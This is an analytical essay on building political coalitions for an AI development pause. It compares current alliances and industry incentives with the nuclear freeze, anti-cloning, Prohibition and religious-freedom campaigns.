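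Smaller companies object for a different reason. David Bellamy works at a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates and estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he says that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model "is going to dominate the market share". Alvaro Bedoya, who served on the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, expects that rivals shut out of a market would have to sell themselves to a larger company or close.

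Bannon has made the same complaint about a cartel. WYSO's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) reports that he also fears new rules would let the largest laboratories shift their financial risks onto the public. But his position is close to Amodei's. He demands a slowdown and a regulator, perhaps modelled on the old Atomic Energy Commission, but opposes a halt to American development. Like Bannon, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Bannon's disagreement with him is mostly about who would write the rules and who would profit from them.

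Bannon's position is also bad news for supporters of an immediate pause. He signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but he would apparently let American companies keep training models until they came close to building it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why sincere campaigners and self-interested businesses often support the same law. Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, especially on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could give them some of the profits. Yandle thought regulations with both kinds of support were more likely to last.

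The businesses tend to get the details they want. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to fit expensive equipment to remove sulphur, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while mining companies in the eastern states wanted to protect their high-sulphur coal from cleaner western coal. The rule removed much of the western coal's advantage. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler showed in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that a simple limit on emissions could have cleaned the air more cheaply.

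Applied to AI, Yandle's theory predicts that leading companies will support rules that slow their rivals at least as much as themselves, and will resist rules that let rivals catch up. The table uses the example of a laboratory six months behind the leaders to show how much a rule's effect depends on its design.

| Rule | Effect on the laboratory that is behind | Effect on the leaders' advantage |
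|---|---|---|
| Everyone develops at half speed | Needs twelve months to match today's best model | Lasts longer |
| Everyone stops at their current model | Stays behind until the halt ends | Frozen |
| Nobody may go beyond today's best model | Catches up in six months | Disappears |
| Every company must admit outside evaluators | Pays for them from a smaller income | Probably grows |

The leaders have asked for roughly a mix of the first and last rules, as the theory predicts. Amodei promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But someone who sincerely believed that AI could both cure diseases and cause a catastrophe might propose the same thing. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before its rivals had agreed to suggests more than self-interest, since it could delay and embarrass the company.

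A better test would be whether the leaders support a rule that makes AI safer but costs them money, such as a ceiling at the level of today's best model or a requirement that the government choose and pay the evaluators. The opinion article *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large would give Accenture a strong reason not to upset Anthropic.

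The ceiling would address Bellamy's complaint, but some safety campaigners might dislike it too. It would let many more companies build models as dangerous as today's best ones, and a regulator could watch three laboratories more easily than twenty. Campaigners who reject the ceiling for that reason would unintentionally help the leading companies keep their advantage.

Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers never had to meet, so supporters of a halt can benefit from a company's help without letting it join. The $40 million Anthropic gave to Public First Action, a group that wants binding rules on frontier laboratories, may help elect legislators who would also vote for stronger rules. But if Anthropic joined the alliance and helped draft its bill, Bannon could call the whole project a cartel, and the left would see a slowdown the companies had designed for themselves. Anthropic would also have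 good reason to argue for pacing instead of a pause. It makes sense for the alliance to welcome a company's public support for a particular clause but refuse its money, as long as the Future of Life Institute can keep funding the alliance.

Employees are easier to include than the companies themselves. Many own shares in their companies, but they know things that campaigners don't, and they can support measures that their employers have not proposed. The two employees who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill made it harder to dismiss as the work of people who don't understand the technology.

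### Violence at the edge of the movement

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto listing other AI executives' names and home addresses. Transformer reports that he had written about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public online forum over about two years. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the house.

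PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". In an earlier, milder case, the Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, just over two weeks after hiring him. He had told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut down AI development.

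A narrow movement would not be safer from such violence. The suspect seems to have feared extinction, and someone who thinks everyone is about to die can more easily excuse violence than someone angry about an electricity bill. But many who celebrated the attack online seem to have been outsiders who dislike billionaires in general, and a broad movement would try to recruit people like them. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect. This is plausible, though an open forum can't do much about a member who decides to act alone.

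Researchers have studied whether a movement's extremists, its "radical flank", help or hurt its moderates. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that donations to moderate American civil-rights groups had risen as other groups became more militant. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in experiments on the animal-rights and climate movements that reading about a group with radical tactics made people more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderate group seemed reasonable by comparison. A group with radical aims but ordinary tactics had no such effect.

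Studies of real violence are less encouraging. Omar Wasow concluded in 2020 that violent protests in the 1960s pushed white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided the 1968 presidential election. In 2015, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to remove a government or win independence. Armed groups fighting for the same cause did not make these campaigns more successful overall, and seem to have hurt them indirectly by discouraging people from taking part.

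Even the favourable findings offer little to supporters of a pause. Leicht argued in the spring that a radical flank could not help them, because no moderates were asking for a gentler version of what they wanted. Moderate Democrats had called the data-centre bill "idiocy" within hours of its introduction. By September some moderates were asking for a gentler version, such as Ro Khanna, who proposed inspections, though the Hugging Face attack is a likelier reason than anything the radicals did. If violence now made anyone look reasonable by comparison, it would probably be those moderates, who want development to continue under supervision. PauseAI would again have to explain why the suspect had been in its forum, and a pastor considering joining the alliance would have to answer to his congregation for that connection.

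## What became of earlier alliances to halt a technology?

American churches have worked with unlikely partners to halt a technology before. In the early 1980s they joined unions, pacifists and some Republicans in calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Twenty years later, anti-abortion groups campaigned against human cloning alongside some feminists and environmentalists. Most of the public agreed with both campaigns, but neither got the law it wanted.

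### One sentence about nuclear weapons

In 1979 the main American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes how Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them in December 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. She published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It was four pages long, but supporters had to remember only one sentence, which asked for a "mutual freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons" and of the missiles and aircraft that carried them.

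The peace groups had to compromise to support a bilateral nuclear freeze, which left existing arsenals in place and could not happen without Moscow's agreement. Forsberg had already dropped a second demand, against military intervention abroad, which would probably have put off many people who feared nuclear war but supported American foreign policy. The organisers also turned down East Coast peace groups' offers to host their headquarters and chose St Louis instead, to look less like the usual protesters.

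Organisers of the nuclear freeze campaign planned to win over peace groups first, then large national organisations, then the general public, and to enter electoral politics last. But supporters in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot as early as November 1980, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. Ronald Reagan, who promised a military build-up, carried 33 of the 62 towns on the same day, and the freeze passed in 30 of those, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study of how Reagan's White House responded to the movement.

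In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the nuclear freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. That autumn, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states with about a third of the American electorate, and it won in nine of them. In polls from 1982 and 1983, an average of 72 per cent supported it and about 20 per cent opposed it.

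Twenty-five national unions supported the nuclear freeze. The AFL-CIO joined them in October 1983. A year earlier it had declined to endorse California's ballot measure because it wanted the Senate to ratify SALT II, an existing arms treaty, first. Nearly every large religious body also supported the freeze, except the fundamentalist denominations. Evangelical leaders quarrelled over it publicly. Billy Graham, the most famous American evangelist, spoke for the campaign, while Jerry Falwell of the Moral Majority bought newspaper advertisements attacking "freezeniks". Most evangelicals seem to have disagreed with Falwell, since they favoured a freeze by more than three to one in a Gallup poll.

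The second draft of the US Catholic bishops' pastoral letter on war called for a "halt" to new nuclear weapons. After objections from European bishops, the Vatican and the Reagan administration, the drafting committee changed "halt" to "curb". It restored "halt" a few days before the final meeting, as Cort recounts in *The Bishops Stay the Course*. The bishops approved the letter by 238 votes to 9 on 3 May 1983.

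Wittner slightly overstates the case when he counts the Catholic Church among the freeze's supporters. In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the National Conference of Catholic Bishops recommended a halt to new weapons but warned that the recommendation "is not to be identified with any specific political initiative". The bishops supported the campaign's demand without joining the campaign, much as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported the "spirit" of the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

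White House staff looked for a way to separate Catholics from the campaign. An anonymous letter that circulated in the administration in December 1982 proposed using "THE ABORTION ISSUE". The writer thought Reagan could win back Catholic voters by reminding them how firmly he opposed abortion. Some Catholics were already comparing abortion with nuclear war. James Hitchcock, an editor at the *National Catholic Register*, pointed out that nuclear war had killed nobody since 1945, whereas abortions took place every minute. The bishops responded by condemning abortion in their letter on nuclear weapons and asking peace activists who disagreed to think again. This kept the letter acceptable to Catholic conservatives, but it can't have pleased the feminists in the campaign.

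Reagan also attacked the movement's loyalty, telling reporters that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate it. He repeated the claim after the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that neither the FBI nor the CIA had evidence that the Soviets were directing the movement.

### What the House agreed to

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution in March 1982. That August, the House voted 204 to 202 to replace its own version with a Republican text that supported Reagan's negotiations, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*. Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections, and the new House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops' vote.

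Its opponents had spent weeks amending it. Voteview's summary of the final text shows what they achieved:

- American and Soviet negotiators would decide "when and how" to freeze.
- Either country could replace an old weapon with a new one of the same type.
- Until both countries had ratified an agreement, nothing in the resolution would stop the United States from modernising and deploying its weapons.

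Another amendment, which passed by 225 to 191, would let the United States leave the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a "reasonable, specified period". It worked much like a sunset clause. Reagan called it "especially welcome" in a statement the next day (Reagan Library, 1983).

The resolution wasn't binding either, and NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* said Reagan was expected to veto it if the Senate ever agreed. According to Illinois Issues (1983), the final text neither endorsed his policy nor totally repudiated it.

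Twenty days later the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, according to Voteview. At least 80 members must have voted for both the freeze and the missile, because 278 had supported the freeze, only 186 opposed the MX, and about ten didn't vote on it. The two votes were consistent because the freeze resolution allowed new missiles until there was a treaty, so a member could please freeze supporters at home and still vote for the weapon those supporters most wanted to stop.

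The Senate was less supportive, setting the nuclear freeze aside by 58 votes to 40 in October 1983 and by 55 to 42 a year later.

The campaign's allies came much closer to stopping the MX missile than to winning a freeze. In December 1982 the House refused money to build it. The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983) reports that an amendment to cut $2.6 billion for the first 27 missiles failed that July by only 220 to 207. In March 1985 the House approved more missiles by 219 to 213, with 61 Democrats in favour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes MX Funding, 219-213*. Later that year Congress capped the number in silos at 50, half of what Reagan had wanted. The missile's opponents had help from members who supported nuclear weapons but didn't believe the MX would survive a Soviet attack in the silos Reagan had chosen.

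### How the freeze campaign lost its momentum

Fear of the Reagan administration had done a lot to hold the freeze alliance together. Reagan's officials spoke openly of fighting and winning a nuclear war, which frightened people who had never joined a protest. Once he changed his tone, they had less to fear. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze resolution, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him the previous summer that such technology would be an effective reply to freeze supporters. The plan let Reagan say that he too wanted to end the nuclear threat, and that he could do it without trusting Moscow.

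The Soviet Union also damaged the campaign by shooting down a Korean airliner in September 1983. A mutual freeze required some trust in the Soviets, or at least a way to check what they did.

The Democrats put the nuclear freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, failed to make arms control a central issue, and Reagan won 49 states. News coverage of the freeze had already declined. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE, an older anti-nuclear group, and the combined organisation took the name Peace Action in 1993.

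Maar blames politicians who used the freeze to get elected and then weakened it. A history published by Macmillan blames the movement's moderation and suggests that a militant wing would have made it harder to co-opt. Both explanations may overstate what the campaigners could have achieved, because they demanded a treaty, which only the president could negotiate, and he opposed it. But they could have insisted that anyone who claimed to support the freeze also vote against the MX missile.

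### Did it fail?

The freeze campaign did not achieve a freeze. But in December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles, and in 1991 George H. W. Bush signed another that cut long-range weapons. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to these treaties.

Wittner thinks the nuclear freeze campaign had a great deal to do with the turn toward arms control in the 1980s. In April 1982, shortly after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner also argues that Western peace activists influenced Gorbachev, who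 met them often and took some of their advice.

In White House files cited by Maar, William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge." Another aide, James Cicconi, advised adopting "freeze language" because without it the administration wouldn't co-opt much of the movement.

Others credit Reagan himself. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, points out that as an actor in 1945 Reagan belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons. If he had hoped for that for forty years, he may not have needed protesters to persuade him. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues instead that the Reagan and Bush administrations shaped the cuts to support American military primacy. J. Michael Hogan, in *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign* (1994), doubted that the movement had much influence and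 thought its public support was shallow. Polls of the time partly support his view, since most people liked the idea of a freeze but not one that left the Soviet Union ahead.

The political scientist David Meyer takes a middle position. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), he attributes the nuclear freeze movement's rapid growth to both changes in nuclear policy and activists' efforts. In 2012 he described the result as "both less and more than what most activists imagined possible". In *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?*, published that year, he recalls that Reagan ran for re-election as a "born-again arms controller". Most activists didn't believe Reagan, but he went on to negotiate large cuts.

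The dates don't settle whether the freeze movement pushed Reagan into signing his treaty. He signed it when the movement was at its weakest, which suggests that he wasn't giving in to it. But three Soviet leaders had died between 1982 and 1985, so even if he had wanted to sign earlier, he might have had nobody to sign with. The White House files prove that his staff feared the movement and borrowed its language, but not that they cancelled a weapon because of it. Most likely, the movement made Reagan talk about arms control before the 1984 election, and Gorbachev then took him up on it. Wittner goes too far when he writes that the campaign secured its objectives by the early 1990s, because the United States was still deploying a new submarine missile, the Trident II.

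Supporters of an AI pause can take some encouragement from Reagan's change of mind. But he changed his language while he still had an election to win, an incentive Trump lacks because he cannot run for president again.

The demand has outlasted the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) asked the nuclear-armed states for a "mutual and verifiable halt", nearly the same words Forsberg's supporters had used.

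### Cloning: nearly everyone opposed the worst use

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. Within days President Clinton barred the use of federal money for cloning human beings. In June his National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended a law against trying to create a child by the same method. The commission wanted the law to expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

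The proposal to ban human cloning had unusually broad support. In a 2001 Gallup poll, 88 per cent of Americans called cloning humans morally wrong. Scientific societies and biotechnology companies also opposed cloning babies, partly because so many cloned animals died or were born with defects.

They did want to clone embryos for research. The first step is the same as in cloning a baby, but instead of placing the embryo in a womb, scientists take stem cells from it after about five days, which destroys it. Research cloning became much more attractive in November 1998, when a team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells. Doctors hoped to grow replacement tissue that a patient's body wouldn't reject, because it would carry the patient's own genes.

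The National Right to Life Committee and the Catholic bishops considered research cloning even worse than cloning a baby, because it created a human life in order to destroy it. Some people on the left opposed it for other reasons. Judy Norsigian, a co-author of the feminist health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, worried about the women who would have to take powerful drugs to supply the eggs. Friends of the Earth feared that cloning would lead to genetically designed children. Early in 2002 Jeremy Rifkin, a longtime critic of biotechnology, gathered dozens of progressives in support of a law against cloning for either research or reproduction.

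These allies could work together despite disagreeing about abortion, but the disagreement limited what they could do. Norsigian and other feminists who supported abortion rights couldn't say that an embryo was a person, and several of them preferred a moratorium on research cloning to a permanent ban. Most abortion-rights groups stayed out of the alliance because a law that protected a five-day-old embryo might later help restrict abortion.

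The feminists' worry about eggs proved justified. Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, fraudulently claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos. He had used more than 2,000 eggs, some of them from junior members of his laboratory.

### From agreement to deadlock

Congress tried several times to turn this agreement into law.

1. **The Senate, February 1998.** Republican leaders brought up a bill against creating any cloned human embryo. Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, both Democrats, proposed a ten-year ban that covered only cloned babies. The Republican bill needed 60 votes to proceed and got 42, with 54 against. Several Republicans voted no after patients' groups and scientists objected.
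2. **The House, July 2001.** Members first rejected a ban on cloned babies alone, by 249 votes to 178. They then passed a ban on both uses by 265 to 162, with prison sentences of up to ten years. More than 40 of the 265 votes came from outside the Republican party.
3. **The Senate, 2002.** Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored a ban on both uses. Feinstein and Kennedy's rival bill had the support of Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who opposed abortion but thought that life began in the womb rather than in a laboratory dish. Neither side had 60 votes, and the Senate voted on neither bill.
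4. **The House again, February 2003.** The wider ban passed by 241 to 155. Republicans had regained the Senate by then, but they still didn't have 60 votes, and the bill went no further.

The table shows how the two sides seem to have ranked the possible outcomes, judging by how they voted and what they said.

| | Ban on both uses | Ban on cloned babies only | No federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents of all cloning** | First choice | Last choice | Second choice |
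| **Supporters of research cloning** | Last choice | First choice | Second choice |

Both sides wanted to ban the cloning of babies, but each had enough senators to block the other's bill, so no ban became law.

Opponents of research cloning were horrified by cloned babies, yet they preferred no law to one that banned only reproductive cloning. The National Right to Life Committee called the narrower bill "clone and kill", because scientists could legally create cloned embryos but would commit a crime if they let one develop into a child. Opponents also argued that once laboratories had a stock of cloned embryos, it would be very hard to stop somebody from using one, since a doctor can transfer an embryo to a womb in a few minutes in a private clinic. The narrower law would also have taken away their best argument, since many legislators supported the wider ban mainly to prevent cloned babies.

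Supporters of research also refused to compromise, though accepting the wider bill would have given them a ban on cloned babies. In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics offered a middle course. All its members opposed cloned babies, and ten of the 17 proposed a four-year moratorium on research cloning to give the country time to decide. Scientists thought four years was a long time to delay possible treatments, and the proposal didn't break the deadlock.

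In 2007, after Democrats had won the House, their leaders finally held a vote on a bill to ban only the cloning of babies. Almost everyone opposed that kind of cloning, but opponents of cloning helped to defeat the bill by 213 votes to 204.

Britain avoided a similar deadlock. In November 2001 a court found that cloned embryos fell outside existing rules. Less than three weeks later, Parliament made it a crime to place one in a womb but let licensed laboratories continue their research. Opponents of embryo research objected there too, but the government had a majority and didn't need their support.

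Members of the United Nations had the same dispute as the Americans. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloned babies in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban cloning for research, and in November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the discussion. In March 2005 the Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A country that wanted to continue its research could read "inasmuch as" to mean "to the extent that". Britain voted against the declaration anyway and said it wouldn't be bound by it.

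Some of what the allies wanted became law through state legislation and federal spending bills. More than a dozen states passed laws on cloning. California prohibited only cloning to produce babies, while Arkansas also prohibited cloning for research. Since 1996, Congress has attached a clause to its annual spending bills that denies federal money to research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. It has renewed the clause every year because few members will vote down a whole spending bill over it. In 2015 it used the same method to stop federal regulators from considering proposals to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo.

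Nobody is known to have cloned a baby, but the alliance can't take much credit for that, because the procedure remains dangerous and few people want it. The quarrel over research became less urgent after scientists in Japan and Wisconsin turned human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells in 2007, without using eggs or embryos.

### An embryo and a training run

Opponents of superintelligence face a similar choice between a narrow measure and a wider one. Rice, Bannon and Sanders all support prohibiting superintelligence, just as nearly everyone opposed cloning babies. They haven't agreed to pause the less capable models that come before it, which are useful in themselves, as cloned embryos were to scientists. In both cases, supporters of the wider measure make the practical argument that a ban on the last step will come too late if the earlier steps are legal.

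Whether AI campaigners end up in the same deadlock depends on how they rank the outcomes. Those who want a pause can support a ban on superintelligence alone, and keep asking for the rest, if they prefer that ban to no law. But some of them believe that a weak law would do harm, and they might reject the narrow ban, as the opponents of cloning did in 2007. They might then help the industry to defeat a ban they have already signed up to.

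### Where the comparison with AI fails

The government owned the weapons that Forsberg wanted to freeze. Congress had to approve the money for each new batch of missiles, so either house could stop the MX by refusing, and the missile's opponents came within a few votes of doing so. AI companies pay for frontier training with their own and their investors' money, so Congress can't halt it by withholding funds.

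Nuclear weapons were also easier to monitor than frontier AI. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, and instruments could detect most underground tests from abroad. Warhead production was harder to observe, which is one reason critics said nobody could verify a complete freeze. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the images don't show what the computers inside are doing. Unlike a missile, a trained model can be copied to another country in hours.

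Forsberg could tell Americans that the two superpowers were roughly equal, so a freeze would be fair to both. Reagan replied that the United States was behind and a freeze would lock it into "a position of inferiority". Campaigners can answer a president who thinks his country is behind by offering to freeze both sides at the same level, but Trump thinks his country is ahead and would gain nothing from that offer.

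There was almost no demand for cloned babies and no large company planned to sell them, whereas frontier AI has hundreds of millions of users and the backing of some of the world's richest companies. Research cloning is a closer match to AI because patients and biotechnology companies wanted it, and opponents of cloning never managed to ban it.

The difference in demand also changes the consequences of a deadlock. While the Senate argued about cloning, nobody was known to have produced a cloned baby, which both sides feared. If the Senate deadlocks over AI, the companies can keep training more capable models in the meantime.

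## What became of earlier alliances between political opponents?

Most of the public supported the campaigns for a nuclear freeze and a cloning ban, but neither campaign got the law it wanted. Other alliances between opponents succeeded. One put a ban on alcohol into the Constitution in 1919, another passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act in 1993, and a third shortened some federal prison sentences in 2018. The ban on alcohol lasted less than fourteen years. The other two laws are still in force, though many of the people who passed them have since fallen out.

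### One test for every politician

Howard Hyde Russell founded the Anti-Saloon League in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893. Older groups had hampered the fight against alcohol by taking on other causes. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union also campaigned for public ownership of utilities and for vegetarianism, and the Prohibition Party had policies on forests and the post office. Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*, an extract from Daniel Okrent's history of Prohibition, describes how Russell and his organiser Wayne Wheeler campaigned only against alcohol. The League supported any politician who voted "dry", whatever his party and even if he drank, and tried to defeat the rest.

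Wheeler told the journalist Lincoln Steffens, "I do it the way the bosses do it, with minorities." If two candidates each have 45 per cent of the vote and the remaining 10 per cent care only about drink, that 10 per cent chooses the winner, even though it would be badly outnumbered in a referendum on alcohol.

In Ohio the League opposed 70 sitting legislators, nearly half the total, and beat all of them. Then it turned on the Republican governor, Myron Herrick. He had signed its bill to let towns vote on closing their saloons, but only after insisting on changes. The League held more than 300 rallies against him in 1905. He lost, while every other Republican on the statewide ticket won.

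The League asked its allies only for dry votes, so they didn't have to like one another. Sinclair (2010), in *Putting together the Dry coalition*, explains what several of them hoped to gain. Progressives wanted to break the saloons' hold on city politics. Suffragists expected women to vote dry, and they shared an enemy with the League. In Oregon, for example, brewers and liquor wholesalers had asked every retailer in the state to find 25 votes against women's suffrage. White Southerners supported Prohibition for economic, racial and moral reasons, but many wanted to keep women and Black people from voting. A suffragist who worked for Prohibition was therefore helping some of her own opponents. Carrie Chapman Catt, a suffrage leader, came to think that women would have won the vote two generations earlier without the prohibition movement.

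Some allies expected opposite results from Prohibition, so if it sobered up workers, one side would be disappointed. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, thought employers used drink to keep workers in a stupor, while employers thought saloons made workers harder to manage. Dighe's *Reversal of Fortune* finds that the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller gave $5,000 to the League's Colorado branch in May 1914, during a long and violent strike at his family's mining company there, and another $5,000 later that year. His son called the Colorado gifts "the outgrowth of our large business interests in the state". The Rockefellers were also lifelong Baptist teetotallers, and Dighe thinks religion explains most of their support.

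### From dry towns to the Constitution

The League began with towns and counties, then moved to states. *Going Dry* (Humanities, 2011) reports that nearly half the area of the country was dry by 1913. That year Congress overrode President Taft's veto of the Webb-Kenyon Act, which banned shipments of alcohol into dry states, with a House vote of 246 to 95. Supporters of an AI pause would have to win a similar vote against Trump, but the League had spent twenty years building local support before it tried.

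The League also removed a practical objection to Prohibition, which was that the federal government relied on liquor taxes for as much as 40 per cent of its revenue. It helped western populists win ratification of the amendment that allowed a national income tax. Campaigners for a pause have not yet found a comparable answer to Trump's worry about the stock market.

With the new tax in place, the League announced a campaign for a constitutional ban at its 1913 convention in Columbus, as Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* records. A first attempt in the House in December 1914 got 197 votes to 190, well short of two-thirds. After the 1916 elections, the League had the votes it needed. The Senate approved the Eighteenth Amendment by 65 to 20 in August 1917, and the House approved its version by 282 to 128 that December. Ratification took 394 days and was completed on 16 January 1919,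 when Nebraska became the thirty-sixth state to ratify the amendment, making up the necessary three-quarters.

Humanities considers it unlikely that any of this would have happened if the United States had stayed out of the First World War, but the war probably sped up ratification more than it created support for the amendment. Voters had elected the dry Congress five months before the country entered the war, and 23 states already had some form of dry law. The war did help the League, which told Americans to save grain for food and reminded them that the big brewers had German names. Wheeler also secretly instigated a Senate investigation, which revealed that brewers had supplied much of the money of the German-American Alliance, a civic group that opposed Prohibition.

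### Why the drys lost their allies

The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and many of its supporters assumed they would still be able to buy beer and light wine. In October 1919, Congress overrode President Wilson's veto to pass the Volstead Act, which enforced the ban and set the limit at half a per cent of alcohol. The drys got their strictest terms but surprised some of the people who had helped them win. A law against superintelligence could surprise its supporters in the same way if they pass it before defining superintelligence.

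Prohibition had never been popular in cities, and some leaders of the Anti-Saloon League insulted the people who lived there. William Anderson, who ran its New York branch, and the Methodist bishop James Cannon disparaged Catholics. Italian, Irish and Jewish immigrants had good reason to think Prohibition was aimed at them. The progressives had joined a campaign for public health and clean government, but it now sounded more like a campaign against foreigners.

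Enforcement was poor. Wheeler filled the federal Prohibition Bureau with people who owed him their jobs, and many of its agents took bribes. New York's police commissioner once estimated that the city had 32,000 illegal drinking places.

People who changed sides on Prohibition had often supported it because of the effects they expected. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican and well-known supporter of Prohibition, left her party's national committee in 1929 to campaign for repeal, according to The Mob Museum. The temperance movement had promised to protect the home from drink, but Sabin argued that Prohibition itself now threatened the home. Her women's organisation had well over a million members by 1933, National Geographic reports.

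John D. Rockefeller Jr. stopped giving money to the League in 1926. In June 1932 he published a letter calling for repeal, complaining that respect for the law had collapsed and that drinking had generally increased. He was probably wrong about the drinking, since Dighe cites later research estimating that people drank less under Prohibition. But Rockefeller could see the illegal bars in New York and not the drop in drinking elsewhere. Supporters of an AI pause would face a harder version of this problem, because everyone would notice the lack of new products and nobody could point to a disaster that hadn't happened.

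The Depression ended what support for Prohibition remained. Income-tax receipts fell as people earned less, so the government needed liquor taxes again. Franklin Roosevelt promised repeal and won the presidency by a landslide in November 1932. Although the economy was clearly the main reason, politicians took the result as a mandate for repeal. Kyvig (1979), in *Repealing National Prohibition*, reports that a repeal amendment fell only six votes short in the outgoing House that December. In February 1933 the Senate passed it by 63 to 23 and the House by 289 to 121. Of the 19 senators present for both the 1917 and 1933 votes, 13 switched from supporting Prohibition to supporting repeal.

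Prohibition ended on 5 December 1933, when Utah became the last state needed to ratify its repeal. Clarence Darrow, a famous lawyer who opposed Prohibition, had predicted that it would last forever, because thirteen states could block repeal and more than thirteen were hopelessly dry. Prohibition's supporters had put it in the Constitution, where it was hardest to remove, but that did very little to protect it once they had lost their allies.

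The alliance that won repeal was also an odd one. It included Sabin's women, industrialists such as Pierre du Pont, trade unionists and a committee of lawyers. They never agreed on how governments should regulate alcohol afterwards, and Rockefeller thought that was wise, because repeal would be "far less possible if coupled with an alternate measure". They refused a compromise that would have let Congress go on banning saloons, and the Senate struck it out by a single vote, 33 to 32. The alliance then disbanded. According to the account in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the lawyers' treasurer wrote a personal cheque for $6.66 to cover an overdrawn account and closed the books. They could disband because states now controlled alcohol and nobody had to maintain a national ban, whereas an alliance that won an AI pause would have to stay together to maintain it.

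### Religious freedom: a principle without its cases

In April 1990, in *Employment Division v. Smith*, the Supreme Court upheld Oregon's refusal to pay unemployment benefits to two drug counsellors who had lost their jobs for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in a Native American Church ceremony. The Court ruled that the Constitution gives believers no exemption from a law that applies to everyone. Until then, judges had often asked whether the government had a very good reason to burden somebody's religion.

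The ruling alarmed groups that had spent years fighting each other over school prayer and abortion. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), People for the American Way, the National Association of Evangelicals, Jewish organisations, the Latter-day Saints and the Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative lobby, joined in asking Congress to restore the old test. Their concerns could differ: a Jewish group might worry about a soldier barred from wearing a skullcap, and an evangelical group about a church barred from opening a soup kitchen in a residential street.

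Abortion delayed the coalition behind the Religious Freedom Restoration Act for most of three years. The Catholic bishops and the National Right to Life Committee feared that if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, women would use the act to claim a religious right to an abortion. Some Republicans introduced a rival bill that ruled out such claims, which the liberal groups would not accept. The question became less urgent in 1992, when the Court upheld the core of *Roe*. The original bill's supporters also stated on the record that it was neutral on abortion, and the bishops came to support it.

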